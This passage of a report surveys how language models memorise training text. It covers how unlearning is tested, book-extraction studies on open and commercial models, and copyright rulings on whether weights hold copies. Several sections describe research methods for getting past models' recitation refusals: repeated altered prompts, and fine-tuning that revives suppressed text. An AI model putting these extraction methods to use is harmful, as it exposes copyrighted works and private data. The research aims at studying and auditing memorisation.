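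After training on 1 trillion tokens, the model lost about one percentage point on subject tests when the researchers kept only the most relevant quarter of its experts, while a standard mixture-of-experts model lost ten. With an eighth of the experts, the losses were 3 and 15 points. These tests show that a small group of experts is enough for a subject, but not that the remaining experts store nothing about it. A developer who wanted to remove a subject would need to delete the relevant experts and test the rest for remaining knowledge of it.

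Roland and colleagues keep labelled modules but add fewer neurons than a full expert needs. In their method, only some of the updates from sensitive text reach the shared weights, whereas in NULLs all of them do, and they think this difference may be important. It should leave less of the sensitive text in the shared weights after a module is removed, but withholding so much training from those weights would be a serious drawback if every document had its own module.

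They also tested how well the method works with more modules by increasing the number of separate topics in a collection of children's stories from 4 to 20, while keeping the total amount of text on these topics fixed. The model still did nearly as well as an ordinary one on topics whose modules were on, but it retained slightly more about topics whose modules were off. Neither paper compares the two methods on the same sources.

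## Testing what the model can still reproduce

A developer who has rewritten neurons or switched off a source's sinks still needs evidence that the content is gone. Each test tries only one way of recovering the content, so a model that passes could still reproduce it in another way. The table lists seven tests, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
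|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | The passage is no longer the model's first choice | Less probable outputs |
| Sampling and beam search | The passage did not appear in a stated number of attempts | Rarer outputs and other prompts |
| Reworded prompts | The suppression does not depend on one prompt | Prompts that nobody tried |
| Close paraphrase in the output | The model does not produce near-copies | The same content in quite different words |
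| Optimised prompts | An automatic search found no prompt that works better than on a model that never saw the text | A better search |
| Compression of the weights | The edit survives rounding | Information that rounding does not expose |
| Further training | The model learns the text no faster than one that never saw it | Longer training, or training on other text |

The order is approximate. An edit can survive compression and still fail when someone rewords the prompt, so anyone who claims removal should report all seven results.

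### How much a pass is worth

If a model produces a passage with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is:

P(at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an edited model still produces a passage in 1% of random samples, greedy decoding will probably miss it, and 15 random samples will miss it 86% of the time. A tester would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it. Beam search can take much less computation. Cooper and colleagues estimate that it can extract some low-probability passages with about as much computation as 20 samples.

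No realistic number of samples can show that a passage is gone from a model. If the passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹, a tester making a thousand attempts per second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to be reasonably sure of generating it. Yet for the books that Cooper and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 70B gave no passage of comparable unseen prose a probability above 10⁻²¹. An edit that lowers a passage's probability from 0.5 to 10⁻¹⁰ would therefore end practical extraction but leave clear evidence of memorisation.

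Cooper and colleagues propose a formal test for such evidence. The tester scores the passage and *N* similar passages that the model can't have seen, then calculates:

p-value = (1 + number of unseen passages scoring at least as high) / (N + 1)

If four of 999 unseen passages score as high as the suspected one, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. With 20 unseen passages, the p-value cannot fall below 1/21, or about 0.05. Cooper and colleagues stress that a high p-value is not evidence that the model has forgotten the passage, because another prompt might still reveal it.

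The test detects only probabilities that are too high, but after an edit, a tester should also check for probabilities that are too low. A model that was never trained on a passage would give it about the same probability as other unseen text, so a much lower probability suggests that the edit is suppressing the passage rather than erasing it.

Exact matching also misses near-copies. When Cooper and colleagues allowed up to five token changes in a 50-token continuation, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* they could extract from Llama 3.1 70B within 100,000 attempts rose from 12.3% to 18.7%. This looser test still wouldn't detect a free paraphrase. That may be acceptable for a copyright claim about wording, but a reworded sentence exposes a private address just as much as the original does.

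Optimised prompts have the opposite problem: they can make a model produce text that it never memorised. Under the adversarial compression ratio from the previous section, a sentence counts as memorised if the ratio is above 1. Cooper and colleagues got a ratio above 1 from Llama 2 13B for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training. A failed test therefore needs the same comparison with unseen text, or with a model trained without the content, as in the Harry Potter experiment with NULLs.

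### Why suppressed content comes back

Content can disappear from a model's output but remain readable inside the model. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* cites a 2023 demonstration by Patil and colleagues that supposedly deleted information could still be accessible in intermediate layers. The cancelling neuron in the first section would have this effect if it were in a later layer than the neuron it cancels. The final output would no longer favour "Ouagadougou", but reading the residual stream between the two layers would still reveal the word at 84%. Edits concentrated in the last layers, like most of Output Vector Editing's, seem especially exposed to this kind of reading.

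Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory, and the same paper cites a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that it can bring back supposedly unlearned information. This is probably because many unlearning methods change each weight only slightly. If the quantised model stores weights in steps of 0.1, a change from 0.52 to 0.48 disappears because both values round to 0.5, while a change from 0.52 to 0.30 survives. A few large changes to chosen neurons might therefore survive quantisation better than small changes to every weight, but this needs testing.

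Further training is the hardest test to pass. Fan and colleagues found in 2025 that unlearning methods were not robust to it, which is consistent with how quickly the NPO-edited model recovered in the Harry Potter experiment.

Relearning results are only meaningful if the tester can distinguish recovering old content from learning it again, since any model will reproduce a passage after enough training on it. One solution is to train on part of a book and test on another part, as the NULLs researchers did. Another is to count the training steps the edited model needs and compare this with a model that never saw the content, as Shilov and colleagues did for biology. The comparison model should have the same general ability and related knowledge, because either could also speed up relearning.

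### Books that open and commercial models can recite

The largest recent extraction studies use books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They moved a 100-token window through each book, about ten characters at a time. At each position, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They then measured how much of each book lay in continuations above a given probability.

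| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at least 1% | The same book, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% |

A book can be in the training data without being memorised. All three models had trained on Books3, but they hardly memorised *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta over Llama. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, continuations with a probability of at least 0.1% covered less than 2% of most of the books.

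Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, yet it had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. The researchers used beam search to generate a nearly perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter book from its first few words. Longer prompts, of up to 800 tokens, revealed more memorised text in other books. A developer who tests an edit on random passages with one prompt length could easily miss a book that the model can still reproduce.

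In control tests on books from 2025, which the Llama models could not have seen, the method found only copyright notices and well-known quotations above the 0.1% threshold.

Commercial models are harder to test because outsiders can't see their probabilities, and the models often refuse to recite. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four such models the opening words of a book and asked them to continue it word for word. If a model's continuation was close to the original, they kept asking for more. They counted only near-exact matches at least 100 words long. The table gives the results for the same Harry Potter book.

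| Model | Share of the book extracted | Altered prompts needed to get past a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

The figures come from single runs with different settings for each model, so they are not a ranking of how much each model has memorised. The researchers chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised well, yet most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. They ran the tests in August and September 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

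GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, so the 4.0% measures how well its safeguards worked. The model may have memorised much more.

### Fine-tuning that revives recitation

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when further training weakens such safeguards. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. They then gave the models summaries of excerpts from 81 other books by 47 authors, without any of the original text, and collected 100 outputs for each excerpt. Their main measure was the share of a book's words that the outputs reproduced in runs of at least five words, excluding wording already in the summary.

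Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced an average of 7.36% of a book by this measure, and no run was longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning on novels by Haruki Murakami alone, the three models reproduced an average of 48.54% of books by other authors. The longest runs exceeded 460 words.

The average overstates how much text the models recited. About 77% of the matching words were in runs of only five to nine words, and Cooper and colleagues' work on Wikipedia shows that such short matches are weak evidence. Liu and colleagues used unrelated books as controls and found a much lower rate of chance matches, but those controls don't show how often a model would match a new book with the same plot and characters. Only 5.6% of the matching words were in runs of 50 or more, or roughly 3% of an average book.

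The long runs are much harder to explain without memorisation. In GPT-4o's output for *Coraline*, they covered 68.9% of the book. Since the fine-tuning data did not include the test books, the models must have learned this text earlier.

Liu and colleagues also varied the fine-tuning data and tested the result on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Fine-tuning on public-domain novels by Virginia Woolf revived about as much of the book's text as fine-tuning on Murakami's novels did. Computer-generated stories revived very little, so the format of the task was not enough by itself. The researchers think the fine-tuning works by returning the model to text like that in its original training. This is plausible, but they made the comparison on only one book.

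Llama 3.1 405B shows suppression most clearly, because Meta released versions from before and after it was trained to be an assistant. The original version reproduced up to 92.0% of a test book by the five-word measure. Assistant training lowered the figures to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on Murakami's work raised them again to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

Liu and colleagues did not test models altered by neuron editing or other unlearning methods, but their design would suit such a test. A developer could edit a model to remove one book, fine-tune it on different books, and check whether the removed text comes back. The control would be a model trained without the book and then fine-tuned in the same way.

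### What a model can leak and what it tends to leak

All of these studies try to make a model recite its training data. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, 2026) also measured how often models recite when nobody is trying to extract anything. They used three open models: Comma, OLMo 3 32B, and DFM Decoder, a version of Comma trained further, mostly on Danish text. They collected about 10,000 outputs for each type of prompt and searched the full training data for matches. DFM Decoder counts twice in the table because they checked it against both its original English data and its Danish data.

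| Prompt | Outputs with a run of at least 50 tokens from the training data |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| A new sentence resembling the training data | 1.4% to 2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0% to 13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9% to 41.4% |

To compare a model's tendency to recite with its capability, they calculate:

propensity = rate without an attack / (rate without an attack + rate under attack)

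A propensity of 0.5 means that the two rates are equal. OLMo 3 recited in 41.4% of outputs without a prompt and in 9.0% when given the start of a training document, so its propensity was 41.4/(41.4 + 9.0) = 0.82. With everyday sentences and sentences resembling the training data, no model's propensity exceeded 0.22.

Much of the unprompted text was boilerplate, such as licences, code and web-page templates, but repetition in the training data doesn't explain all of it. Runs of text that occur only once in that data still appeared in 6.6% of Comma's outputs without a prompt, compared with 5.1% when the model was given the start of a document.

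An edit can look successful in a test of ordinary use simply because the unedited model rarely recited the passage there. The tester has to measure how often the model recites it in ordinary use and under attack, both before and after the edit. The usual attack, which prompts the model with the start of a document, can also miss leaks. Prompted this way, the models produced the document's true 50-token continuation in only 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs, and most of the long matches came from other documents. A test that compares each output only with the passage the prompt came from would not count those matches.

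The study also shows that ordinary further training may remove little memorised text. DFM Decoder was trained on 30 billion more tokens than Comma, a third of them from the original collection. The extra training lowered the share of outputs with long matches to that collection from 13.6% to 11.4%.

Barmina and colleagues tested only base models, which have had no assistant training, and their search can't detect paraphrases. The everyday sentences they used are not a sample of real user requests, which might name a book or its author. The researchers warn that a low propensity does not show that a particular document is safe.

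### Whether the weights contain a copy

The difference between memorising text and reproducing it also matters in copyright law. A developer may be able to comply by blocking infringing outputs if only outputs can infringe, but if the weights contain a copy, the model could infringe even when it never reproduces the work. Courts in Germany and England reached opposite results in November 2025 on whether a model's weights contain a copy.

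GEMA, a music collecting society, brought the German case against OpenAI over song lyrics. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the regional court in Munich found that both the outputs and the memorised text encoded in the model can be infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal when they published their paper in January 2026.

In the English case, Getty Images sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to Liu and colleagues, the High Court found that the model "does not itself store the data on which it was trained" and had only learned statistical patterns. They argue that the court might have decided differently if Getty had shown that the weights retained copies.

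The rulings therefore differ partly on the law and partly on the facts. An image generator may have kept very little of a typical photograph, while a language model that reproduces a song's lyrics on request clearly stores them in some form. The English finding about Stable Diffusion does not show that Llama 3.1 70B contains no copy of *1984*.

The Munich court applied its view to a music generator in July 2026, in GEMA's case against the US company Suno. It found that Suno infringed copyright by training the model, storing memorised songs in it, offering it to the public and producing the outputs. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court reasoned that the model copies the original because someone can get the original out of it. The court compared the model to JPEG images and MP3 files, which also store an imperfect version of the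 original. The case concerned six songs, and the ruling bars Suno from producing close imitations of them without permission, according to The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno also has to pay damages.

The English position may change because Getty has appealed to the Court of Appeal (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*). An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini models give infringing answers (Law360, *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*). That opinion concerns outputs, so it does not settle whether the weights are a copy.

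The location of a copy also affects which country's law applies. If a company trains a model in the United States, a British court can't hear a claim that concerns only copying during training. But Liu and colleagues argue that if the weights contain copies, distributing the model in Britain could bring those copies under British law. Training in a country with permissive rules would then offer much less protection.

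US courts have paid more attention to outputs. In two 2025 cases, about Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, judges found that training could be fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. The writers who sued had not shown that the models reproduced their books. Liu and colleagues think the defence could be weaker if text is easy to extract from a model, because earlier rulings in favour of book-scanning projects relied partly on how securely the projects kept the scans.

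### What neuron-level evidence could add

A claimant who can extract a long passage from a model doesn't need to find the neurons that store it, because the extraction already shows that the model contains the wording. Neuron-level evidence would be more useful when a model refuses to recite the passage. The experiment described earlier, which copies chosen weights into a model that wasn't trained on the passage, could show that those weights hold information about it. Usually only the developer could run this experiment, because it requires a second model trained on nearly the same data.

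Failing to find dedicated neurons would be a weak defence, at least under the Munich court's reasoning. A JPEG file is a copy of a photograph even though it has no separate part for each object in the picture. Similarly, a model could hold a complete passage in thousands of weights that it also uses for other text. Finding a few important neurons would not prove that they store the text, because they might only trigger its recitation.

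Neurons could matter more when a court decides what the developer must do. Cooper and colleagues note in their 2025 study that US courts can order the destruction of infringing material, which might include a whole model. A developer could ask for a narrower order if deleting certain weights removed the work and left the rest of the model intact. This is difficult to show for an ordinarily trained model, given how often removed text can be recovered from edited models. It should be easier when each data owner has a separate expert, as in *FlexOlmo*.

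When a developer withholds a source's mask, the memory is switched off, but its content stays in the NULL's weights. Under the Munich court's reasoning, the content would probably still count as a copy, because the developer could get the original out by switching the sinks back on. A US court might instead treat the switch as a safeguard, which could help a fair-use defence if the switch worked reliably. The US Copyright Office took a similar view of output controls in 2025. None of the rulings described here decided whether a switched-off memory counts as removed.

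Separate neurons could even weaken a developer's legal position. If switching on one publisher's sinks makes the model reproduce that publisher's articles, the developer would struggle to argue that the model had learned only general patterns. The legal effect would depend on whether the sinks hold the wording of the articles or only the facts in them, because copyright protects wording but not facts. The Wikipedia experiment with NULLs tested only for facts.

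Permanently setting the sinks to zero would better support a claim of removal. The developer would still need to check whether the backbone and the attention layers learned some of the same text. The most convincing check would be the relearning test, using a model trained without the source for comparison.
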